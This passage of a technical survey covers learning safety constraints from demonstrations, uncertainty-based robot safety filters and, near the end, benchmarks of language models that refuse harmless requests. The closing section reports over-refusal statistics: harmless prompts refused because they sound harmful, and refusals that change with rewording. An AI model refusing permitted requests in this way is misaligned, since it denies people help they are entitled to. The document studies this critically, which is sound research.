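where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the number of steps in a task, ε is the tolerated error in estimating how much each constraint separates agent from expert, and δ is the chance that the estimates are worse than that. With 2²⁵ candidates, ten steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 8,000 tasks, before a constant factor. The maze needed only ten, so the formula is of little use for planning. The guarantee is also an average over new tasks. On average, the agent will be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much, but an unusual task may still lead it somewhere that the demonstrations say nothing about.

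### Safe policies without known goals

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method for learning safety limits from demonstrators whose goals are unknown, such as drivers on a public road. CoCoRL describes each policy by a list of averages, such as the average time the agent spends in each place, and assumes that every safety limit applies to a weighted sum of these averages. If two policies respect such a limit, so does any mixture of them, so the agent may use any policy whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages.

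Suppose one safe policy spends 20% of its time in zone A and 80% in zone C, and another spends 20% in zone B and 80% in C. An even mix of the two, which spends 10% in A, 10% in B and 80% in C, is certainly safe. A policy that spends all its time in C might be unsafe, even though both demonstrators spent most of their time there, because their behavior is consistent with an 80% limit on C. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the set of such mixes can be guaranteed safe.

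In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned constraints from left and right turns at an intersection, and the agent then had to drive straight on. When CoCoRL found a policy within the inferred safe set, that policy was in fact safe. With few demonstrations the set was small, and CoCoRL sometimes found no policy in it. It then used a fallback that stopped the car before the intersection and left it there. The agent needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward.

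Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of past behaviour cannot really generalize and may do very badly on a new task. The intersection test is some evidence against this, since the agent drove straight through safely and well after seeing only demonstrations of turns. An agent that copied the most suitable demonstrator did much worse on the new route and became unsafe when the other drivers changed from defensive to aggressive.

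### Too lenient on one task and too strict on another

A constraint learned from one task can be too strict or too lenient on another. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) showed this in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, using constraints that a person can read. Their program finds the ranges of speed, acceleration and distance to hazards in which the expert operated, and forbids everything outside them. A deeper decision tree produces narrower ranges and therefore a stricter rule. After training, the program deletes the rules that the agent rarely broke while pursuing reward, because these are less likely to reflect something the expert was avoiding.

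The experiments used two simulated robots and two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal. Both tasks had hazards to avoid, and cost measures contact with the true hazards.

| Constraint learned on | Agent trained on | Point robot: reward, cost | Car robot: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal | 13.9, 27.9 | 15.1, 33.7 |
| Push | Goal | 0.5, 4.5 | 0.3, 14.4 |
| Push | Push | 0.6, 26.2 | 0.5, 24.6 |
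| Goal | Push | 0.6, 54.5 | 0.7, 48.7 |

Constraints learned from the goal task were too lenient for the push task, where they doubled the cost without noticeably increasing the reward. Constraints learned from the push task were too strict for the goal task and removed almost all the reward. The push demonstrations came from an agent that had barely learned the task, so it had probably operated in a narrow range of conditions. Constraints transferred better between robots than between tasks. The point robot still earned a reward of 12.2 on the goal task, at a cost of 41.0, when it used the constraints learned from the car on that task.

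Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of German motorway traffic. Most of the rules make sense, such as keeping at least 18.83 metres from the car ahead. But one pushed the agent into the lane to its left under certain conditions, which the researchers doubt is desirable. Another set a minimum speed of 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h), which an agent in a traffic jam could not obey.

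CoCoRL's guarantee does not apply to the safe region in this study. The paper states that a union of boxes is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, but the union of two separate boxes does not contain the points in the gap between them.

### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, a method that lowers the value an agent expects from states unlike the demonstrated ones, without trying to work out what is forbidden. It makes pessimistic estimates for every action in an unfamiliar state, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic made them for untried actions.

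The method responds to two problems with judging whole runs. Some earlier methods multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is permitted. A run of 100 steps, each with a probability of 99%, then scores only 37%, so a few doubtful steps can rule out a good run and make the agent too cautious. The agent may also make the opposite error and take an unsafe step when the estimate for that step is near 50% and the reward is high.

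SafeQIL trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell demonstrated states from states that the agent visits. Its output φ is the estimated probability that a state belongs with the demonstrations. In effect, the agent then learns from a mixed reward,

R = φ × r + (1 − φ) × log φ

where r is the ordinary reward for the task. If r is 1 and φ is 0.9, R is 0.89. If φ is 0.1, R is −1.97. An agent that has strayed into an unfamiliar state can stop these losses by returning to familiar ones, so it learns to recover.

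SafeQIL also caps the value of an unfamiliar state at the estimated value of what the demonstrator did in the most similar demonstrated state. If the agent's estimate for its own state is higher, training pushes it down by an amount that depends on the excess and on 1 − φ. For example, if the demonstrated value is 12, an estimate of 15 comes down, while an estimate of 10 stays as it is.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations, made with a keyboard, for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The agent then trained in the simulator for a million steps, so it could have accidents while learning. The comparison included ICRL and VICRL, which infer a constraint from the demonstrations, and SAC-GAIL, which only imitates them. Each table entry gives reward and then safety cost, averaged over three training runs.

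| Task | No safety method | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5, 49.2 | 5.3, 34.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 7.2, 44.8 | 11.4, 0 |
| Drive in a circle | 58.8, 392.2 | 27.1, 29.3 | 26.3, 5.5 | 11.9, 34.0 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, 299.3 | −3.8, 70.1 | −14.1, 34.7 | 0.1, 98.2 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5, 245.4 | −0.6, 57.2 | −9.1, 55.8 | 0.8, 88.0 | 7.5, 0 |

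SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% in the goal task and by 77% to 93% in the others. Its cost was lower than ICRL's on every task, under both ICRL settings tested. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but its reward collapsed on two of them. On the third, the circle task, where the only constraint is a boundary, VICRL was clearly better, with about the same reward as SafeQIL and a fifth of the cost.

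SafeQIL reduced safety costs, but it earned 81% less reward than the unprotected agent in the goal task and 54% less in the circle task, and its reward was negative in the other two. Safety alone does not explain this loss, because the human demonstrators had no safety costs and still earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL therefore missed reward that was safely available and still entered hazards.

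In the goal task, removing the method's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap lowered the average cost slightly, to 29, but made it vary about five times as much between runs. The cap seems to make the results more consistent, although three runs are too few to be sure.

More demonstrations did not reliably help, even though in the grid each added demonstration could only remove candidates. When SafeQIL had 320 demonstrations instead of 40, its cost rose from 34 to 44 in the goal task and from 57 to 77 in the pushing task. The researchers suspect that the person's driving style changed over several days of recording. Similar states would then have different actions and values, so the caps would conflict. The counting argument avoids this problem by assuming every demonstrator takes the best permitted path.

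Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that SafeQIL may be too conservative or not conservative enough where demonstrations are sparse, and name the discriminator and the search for the nearest state as possible causes. If the discriminator gives a high φ to a dangerous state that looks familiar, both the penalty and the cap nearly disappear. The agent can also learn to avoid a harmless state that the demonstrator never visited, because the discriminator gives it a low φ.

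The search for the nearest state uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between a state's numbers and ignores their size. Two states count as identical if every reading in one is double the reading in the other, so the cap may come from a demonstrator who was moving at half the speed. The published formula selects the state with the lowest similarity, which contradicts the paper's description and is presumably a misprint. The researchers hope to replace this search with a learned similarity measure suited to the task.

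## Robot safety filters that treat unfamiliar predictions as dangerous

SafeQIL measures how unfamiliar a state is by comparing it with demonstrations. If a robot has a model that predicts the results of its actions, designers can instead measure how uncertain the model's predictions are. A robot has to crash to learn what leads to a crash, so Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used this uncertainty to slow robots down so that those crashes could happen at low speed.

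Their neural network took a camera image and a planned series of movements and estimated the chance of a collision. The researchers trained several copies of it on different random samples of the same data. When comparing plans, the robot added a collision cost to each one:

λ × v² × L(m + c × s)

Here v is the speed, m is the average of the copies' raw outputs, and s is their standard deviation. The logistic function L turns any number into a probability, c sets the degree of caution, and λ is the weight of a collision. If m is −3, the estimated chance of a collision is 5% before accounting for s. With c = 1, it rises to 8% if s is 0.5 and to 50% if s is 3. To keep the cost the same when s is 3 as when s is 0.5, the robot would have to travel at about two fifths of the speed.

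In simulation, a quadcopter had to fly at 0.5 metres per second without hitting a pillar. With c = 0, it came close to that speed by the end of training but crashed at high speed along the way. A positive c made the crashes slower, and a very high c kept the quadcopter below its target speed. To check whether any extra caution would have the same effect, the researchers replaced c × s with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100 made it much safer but sharply reduced performance. The disagreement between the copies therefore seems to contain information about the surroundings that a uniform penalty lacks.

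A real quadcopter also had far fewer crashes with the uncertainty term, but it never reached its best speed. Kahn and colleagues suspect its uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, which would leave a robot "perpetually scared". A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, although each setting had only two training runs.

### A filter that works on imagined futures

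Slowing a robot down helps only if slow accidents are harmless, and a vase can break however slowly a robot arm tips it over. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a *latent safety filter*, which overrides such actions. The filter uses a *world model*, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier, ℓ(z), learns from labelled images to output a negative number when a failure, such as a fallen block, is visible and a positive number otherwise.

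The classifier recognizes a failure only once it has happened. To find the states from which failure is unavoidable, the filter also learns a value function:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose a robot is pulling on a block. If it keeps pulling, ℓ goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to −0.2, and if it stops now, ℓ goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.3. V is therefore 0.3, because the robot can still stop. If it pulls for one more step and every action then leads to −0.2, V drops to −0.2 while ℓ is still 0.5.

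The value function, V, learns from sequences that the world model generates, so this stage of training causes no new accidents. When the robot is in use, the filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to. If V is too low in that state, a separate safety policy, trained to keep V high, takes over.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In a recorded failure, the value function flagged step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the last step, 28, when they had fallen. In 50 trials, the arm knocked over a red block 36% of the time without a filter and 20% with one, and all other trials succeeded. With a safety critic that instead blocked actions above a risk threshold, the arm failed in 28% of trials at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.05,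 it failed in 22% and left 70% unfinished.

The filter also worked on a real robot arm that handled an open bag of sweets. The researchers trained one policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. When this policy handled an open bag, the filter reduced the number of spills by 64%.

### The car that jumps to safety

The filter depends on an accurate world model, and gaps in the model's data can make the boundary too wide or too tight. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on data from a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, because the model had no data on right turns.

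Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show the opposite error. Their simulated car had to avoid a circular area and a rectangular one, but the training data contained no examples of a car entering the rectangle. The model predicted that a car driving into the rectangle would suddenly jump out to a safe place. A filter trained on this prediction would let the car drive in.

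As with a safety critic, training favours actions that the model wrongly rates as safe. V takes the maximum over all actions, so one such error is enough to make a state look recoverable.

The error is also hard to detect from the predicted state, because a car in a safe place looks familiar. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, therefore measures how uncertain the model is about the transition, meaning the current state together with the action.

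### From disagreement to a forbidden region

UNISafe uses five or ten small networks, trained on the same recordings, to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs an average prediction and a spread, which estimates the ordinary randomness in the outcome. Measuring uncertainty simply by how much the averages differ would penalize randomness as well as unfamiliarity, because averages learned from a limited number of noisy examples differ even in familiar situations.

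UNISafe instead uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the uncertainty of all the predictions pooled together with the average uncertainty of each one. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ and averages that differ by Δ, it comes to

u = ln(2/(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))))

If the averages differ by 1 and each network predicts a spread of 1, the predictions largely overlap and u is 0.12. If each predicts a spread of only 0.2, they hardly overlap and u is 0.69, close to the maximum for two such networks. The averages differ by the same amount in both cases, but the predictions really contradict each other only in the second.

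A transition counts as unfamiliar if u exceeds a threshold ε, which the researchers set by conformal prediction on recordings held back from training. For the car, they found the level of u that 95% of the steps in each of 500 recorded runs stayed below, then chose ε so that 95% of new runs would have a level no higher than ε. Unlike the quadcopter's threshold, this one limits only false alarms on familiar runs, because the researchers had no examples of unfamiliar dangers. Requiring every step of a run to stay below ε set the threshold so high that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions.

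UNISafe then combines the two kinds of danger into one margin:

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ > 0 scales the uncertainty term. With κ = 1, ε = 1 and ℓ = 0.8, the margin is 0.6 if u is 0.4 and −0.5 if u is 1.5. In the second case, the state counts as a failure although the classifier sees nothing wrong. The value function uses this margin in place of ℓ, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar territory. If even the safest action has a u above ε, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so that a person can take over.

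### How sensitive the threshold is

The researchers tested the threshold on a car that had to stay within a strip of road. They trained the model on 1,000 safe runs that never left the strip, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. Because they could compute which states were truly unsafe, they could measure both how often the filter flagged safe states and how often it missed unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly.

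| Measure of unfamiliarity | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, calibrated threshold | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| UNISafe, threshold 0.3 higher | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| UNISafe, threshold 0.3 lower | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Difference between averages | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Rarity of the predicted state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Raising the threshold by 0.3 allowed another 5% of safe states but let through more than half of the unsafe ones. The main effect of lowering it by the same amount was to block more safe states. A small gap in the forbidden region is probably so harmful because one imagined escape route can make the value function mark a whole area as safe. The last row confirms that the predicted state alone is a poor guide to safety.

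The uncertainty rule helped most when the data contained few failures. In another test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the centre. The data came from 1,000 expert runs that avoided all danger, plus a varying number of random runs. With no random runs, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.84, while the plain latent filter did no better than chance. With 50 random runs, UNISafe scored 0.93 and the plain filter 0.84. With 500, both reached 0.97 because the data included enough failures to train the classifier.

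### Pulling a block from a stack

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. A run counted as unfinished if time ran out before the arm succeeded or failed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
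| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative loss, recorded data only (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative loss, with imagined data (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the plain latent filter. Some of the avoided failures became successes, but more became unfinished runs. UNISafe also overrode the arm's policy about five times as often.

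The paper reports that UNISafe has the lowest failure rate, but this is true only if the last row, the total-uncertainty version, counts as UNISafe. That version uses the difference between averages without removing ordinary randomness. Chance could explain the difference in failure rates, but the difference in success rates is much too large for that. The total-uncertainty version had 18 fewer successes and 2 fewer failures per 100 runs. If an unfinished run does no harm, this tradeoff is worthwhile only when the harm from one failure outweighs the benefit of nine successes.

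The filter trained only on successful runs treated everything unlike a success as dangerous. It succeeded about as often as UNISafe but failed more often, so examples of failure helped even when a filter already avoided unfamiliar predictions.

The two filters with conservative losses lower their estimates for untried actions during training, much as the conservative safety critic raises its estimates of risk. Both did worse than the plain latent filter. COMBO overrode more than half of all steps, yet the arm failed as often as it did with no filter. Seo and colleagues explain that lowering the estimates also moves the point where V crosses zero, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states. They had to choose a new cut-off using held-out data.

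They also tested a milder use of uncertainty, closer to the 2017 collision cost, by training a policy whose reward fell as u rose but which could still enter unfamiliar states. It failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe to this policy lowered the failure rates to 26% and 36% respectively, with 33% and 23% of runs unfinished.

A safety filter that relies on wrong predictions can cause more failures than having no filter. With a different policy, trained to imitate 200 safe runs, the arm failed 44% of the time without a filter and 51% with the plain latent filter. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

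### Jenga with a real arm

The real-world test used the game Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. The researchers recorded 720 runs, including 90 in which the tower fell. These runs can't cover every way a tower might collapse. The researchers replayed the movements from 50 failed runs and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more often, overriding 19% of the steps compared with 8% for the plain filter.

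All 50 recordings had ended in a collapse, so the replays couldn't show how often UNISafe would interfere with a good move. Less systematic evidence comes from a test in which a person controlled the arm with UNISafe on. The person could still tilt blocks and work them loose, and the filter intervened when the movements became erratic.

### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

A robot has usually never seen most of the harmless situations it could meet. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) objected that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision. They compared several detectors of unknown situations and found it difficult to separate the harmless situations from the unsafe ones. A detector's measured performance also depended on how they defined "unknown".

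Seo and colleagues had the same problem when their simulated car had to avoid the central obstacle. A car that avoided it could leave the area covered by the training images. This was safe, but the model had no data there, so UNISafe would have counted it as a failure. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty rule outside the area. They could do this because they ran the simulation and already knew that the area outside was safe. A robot in a new place would not have that information.

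The networks tolerate some changes. When the researchers changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga tower, u stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. But the robot stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images, even if the change didn't make the task more dangerous.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) demonstrated the opposite problem with a simulated car on a slippery patch of road. The car moved 1.5 times as fast on the patch as anywhere in the training data, but the networks' disagreement stayed low, and UNISafe failed to prevent the car from hitting an obstacle. The networks had all learned from the same recordings, in which the car never moved that fast, so they made the same wrong prediction. Disagreement can reveal gaps in the training data, but not changes in the world since the researchers collected it.

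### Margins that follow observed errors

Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the prediction error directly. At each step, it computes the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one inferred from the latest camera image. It then uses the lowest V among all latent states within a certain radius of the next predicted state. Suppose the predicted state has a V of 0.4 and the filter intervenes at 0.15. With a small radius, the lowest nearby V might be 0.3, and the robot continues. After several large errors, the radius grows. The lowest V might then fall to 0.1, and the safety policy takes over.

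The program sets the radius from recent errors, using a version of conformal prediction that adjusts as the robot runs. It chooses the radius so that a certain share of past errors would exceed it, starting at the target miss rate of 20%. If the next error falls outside the radius (a miss), the program lowers that share by 4 percentage points, which widens later radii. If the error falls inside, it raises the share by 1 point. One miss therefore offsets four hits, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20%. An upper limit, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the radius from growing until it includes states that make no physical sense.

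A theorem limits how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. With the settings from one simulated task, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 38.5% of the steps in a 200-step run. This limit is loose, and it applies to prediction errors, not to the number of accidents.

On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the other methods. When the researchers gave the model delayed images or the wrong time step, the new filter had the most successes. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and activating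 the safety policy until the arm stalled.

The new filter also left more runs unfinished, because after it intervened, the original policy had to continue from a position it had never learned to handle. Cao and Bansal consider this acceptable because a stalled robot can try again but can't undo damage such as a broken vase.

Another test ran the filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When replayed throws suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, because the movement was unfamiliar as well as dangerous. When the camera images were delayed by ten frames, or two thirds of a second, each image still looked normal. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold in the published example, and the best of the older filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one.

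The new filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the slippery patch had begun right in front of the obstacle, the first large error might have come too late. As with the quadcopter's warning region, interventions also weaken the calibration, because the recordings may not include the robot's recovery movements.

### Estimating friction and mass during a run

A wider margin compensates for a wrong prediction, but some shields correct the prediction itself. The one in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

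ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks trained in advance on robots with varied physical properties. They stay fixed during a run, while the program chooses the weights b₁ to b_k that best fit the latest movements. If one function represented how far the slippery car normally moves, a few steps on the patch would raise its weight to 1.5 and make the predictions right again. The policy also receives the weights, so it can adapt its driving.

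For each candidate action, the shield predicts the clearance from obstacles and subtracts an allowance based on recent prediction errors. It then picks at random among the best actions that still have clearance left. If none do, it takes the action with the highest score. To save time, it runs this check only when the robot is near an obstacle, which was 7% to 29% of the time in the tests.

The researchers trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass and other properties set between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. Together with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, the shield kept safety violations low and rewards competitive in all four tasks. Some earlier methods also had few violations but earned less reward, even though they received the true values of the hidden properties. Because its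 prediction errors add up, the shield looks only one or two steps ahead, so it may miss dangers that the robot has to avoid earlier.

### Gaussian processes and a trusted backup

All these filters rely on neural networks, whose uncertainty is hard to measure. Goodall and Belardinelli use *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that compare a new input with recorded ones and give each prediction a margin of error. The similarity of two inputs is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them after each variable is divided by its own length scale. The program learns the length scales from the data, and so learns how much a difference in speed counts relative to a difference in position.

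With a single noise-free record, the share of uncertainty that remains at a distance of d length scales is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 22% at d = 0.5, 63% at d = 1 and 98% at d = 2. A record therefore works like the radius in the corridor with the pit, except that its influence fades gradually and the data determine how far it reaches.

The shield also needs a backup controller and a region where that controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup then took over. For each predicted step, it calculates a zone that should contain the true state with high probability, allowing for missing data and random disturbances. It permits the action only if every zone is safe and the last one lies inside the backup's region. Otherwise, the backup acts immediately.

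This shield limits the total risk of an episode, unlike one that applies the same threshold to each decision separately. The permitted risks of all the steps add up to a chosen maximum. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps has a total risk of at most 10%. The proof assumes that the Gaussian processes estimate their own errors correctly. Early in training they did not, and some violations occurred.

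By the end of training, the shield had a perfect safety record in all ten simulated tasks. In seven of them, no other method with perfect safety got a higher reward. Caution sharply reduced reward in a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a set speed. The shielded agent scored 31 points there, while an agent without a shield scored 152 and stayed safe 98% of the time.

The most complex task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot never fell and earned all 1,000 points for staying upright, but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the shield's performance depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region where it is known to be safe.

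## Language models that refuse harmless requests resembling harmful ones

A language model could avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every request, much as the one-legged robot avoided falling by never moving forward. Developers instead train models to refuse only some requests. Here the state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's reply, and the learned prohibition should cover only harmful answers. Giving a harmful answer is a missed danger, and refusing a harmless request is a false prohibition, which researchers call *over-refusal* or false refusal.

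Over-refusal usually happens when a harmless request sounds like a harmful one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast a question about how to shoot someone with one about where to shoot a good photo. Suppose a rule gives each new request the same label as the example it shares the most words with. If "How do I shoot a person?" is labelled forbidden and "Which camera settings suit a portrait?" is labelled permitted, the rule would refuse "How do I shoot a photo?", because that request shares five of its six words with the forbidden example and only "a" with the permitted one.

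### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Robot designers had to decide how to weigh speed against position, but both quantities have units, and a small change in either usually makes only a small difference to the danger. In text, changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a complete rewrite can leave the intent unchanged. Programs can compare sentences by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. But each network produces different distances, and none of them measures harm.

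Harm also depends on facts outside the text of a request. A nurse and a poisoner could ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words. A model that receives only those words has to treat both people alike, just as a rule that received only an agent's position in the corridor had to treat fast and slow agents alike.

People can also disagree about which requests are unsafe. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share a model but need different limits on political requests. They regard the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the model.

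False prohibitions are easier to find in a language model than in a robot, because a tester can write harmless requests and see which ones the model refuses.

### Tests with single requests and with scenarios

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), an early test of over-refusal, contains 250 safe requests with words or topics that suggest harm. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) tests over-refusal on a larger scale with automatically generated requests. Both tests present each request without a preceding conversation.

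Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest to twelve types of request, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe examples. For several types, they made the unsafe examples by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so strangling "a tangled mess of Christmas lights" became strangling a person. People judged the replies of four models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe requests, at least in part, and 81% of the unsafe ones. Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% and 84%. Qwen2-VL refused 91% of the unsafe requests but also about 27% of the safe ones, according to the paper's breakdown by type (its text gives 57%). The models that refused more of the unsafe requests also refused more of the safe ones, as if these three differed mainly in their threshold for refusing.

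The models almost always answered requests for definitions, even of dangerous substances. They refused requests about fiction more often. DeepSeek-Coder, for example, refused 80% of the requests for private details about fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. In some of these cases, the model only said it did not know the number, which the judges counted as a partial refusal.

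Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, with 20 requests for each. Every request was safe within its scenario, but many would have been unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered more than 60% of the requests on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

The design of this test may have caused some of those refusals. The models received the description of the scenario only with the first request. After that, they received each new request with at most their own last four replies, whereas chat programs usually keep much more of the conversation. By the twentieth request, a model could recognize the magical world only if its recent replies mentioned it. If they didn't, a refusal may have been the right response to the text the model received.

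### One request in several wordings

An overall refusal rate does not show whether a model responds consistently to different wordings of the same question. Suppose a test contains 100 harmless questions, each in six wordings, and a model refuses 100 of the 600 requests. It might refuse one wording of every question, in which case users can always get an answer by rephrasing, or it might refuse all six wordings of about 17 questions, in which case rephrasing those questions does not help.

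Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to tell such cases apart. They took 2,000 harmless requests from existing tests, generated five paraphrases of each, and used automatic filters to keep those that preserved the meaning and sounded moderately risky. They sent the remaining 10,724 requests to nine models. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, refused 62% of them. Newer models refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 8.2% (OpenAI's o3).

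For each refused request, their program finds the five most similar requests that the model accepted. It then scores how differently the model processes the refused request and each accepted one:

score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × contrast

Drift is the difference between the embeddings of the words, shift is the difference between the probabilities the model gives those words, and contrast is the difference in how predictable each whole request is to the model. A refusal with an average score of 0.75 or more counts as severely inconsistent. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the requests, but by this measure 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with only 0.4% of Qwen's.

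The score probably does not measure inconsistency. It rises when the model processes the two requests more differently. If a model accepted one request and refused an almost identical copy, all three terms would be close to zero, even though the model would be clearly inconsistent. The program also searches all accepted requests for neighbours, so some neighbours may have a different intent. The refusal rates are more informative, although the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can also occur in helpful answers.

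A simpler check is to count the requests for which the model's decision changes with the wording. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, did this for 300 requests, each in three wordings. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests. The two Claude models did so for 32 to 38 requests.

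### Models that predict their own refusals

Gondil mainly tested whether a model can predict its own refusals. Each model first received a request and predicted whether it would refuse. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model refused across different wordings of the request.

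| Actual refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

The predictions were much less accurate near the boundary. If a model refuses one wording in three, somebody who always predicts that it will answer will be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was about that accurate in the two middle groups, so its predictions there contained almost no information about which wording it would refuse. The Claude models did somewhat better. Llama was biased towards predicting refusal, and wrongly predicted it for nearly a third of the requests that it almost always answered.

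Gondil also concludes that true ambiguity is rare, because hardly any request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three wordings, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the 40% to 60% range would have been almost empty however the models behaved.

The models' boundary for refusal differed from the one in Gondil's labels. They refused only 0.3% of requests labelled "borderline" and 57% of those labelled "likely harmful". Most prediction errors occurred in the "likely harmful" group. Sonnet 4 mispredicted its response to 21% of those requests and 9% of the borderline ones, usually by predicting a refusal and then answering.

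Gondil suggests sending requests to a person when the model is unsure of its prediction about whether it will refuse. This would work for Sonnet 4.5, which gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions and was right about 98% of those. It would work less well for GPT-5.2, which gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Accurate predictions also do not show that the refusals are justified, since a model that refused every question about photography, and always predicted this, would get a perfect score.

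### The stock apology and the reason

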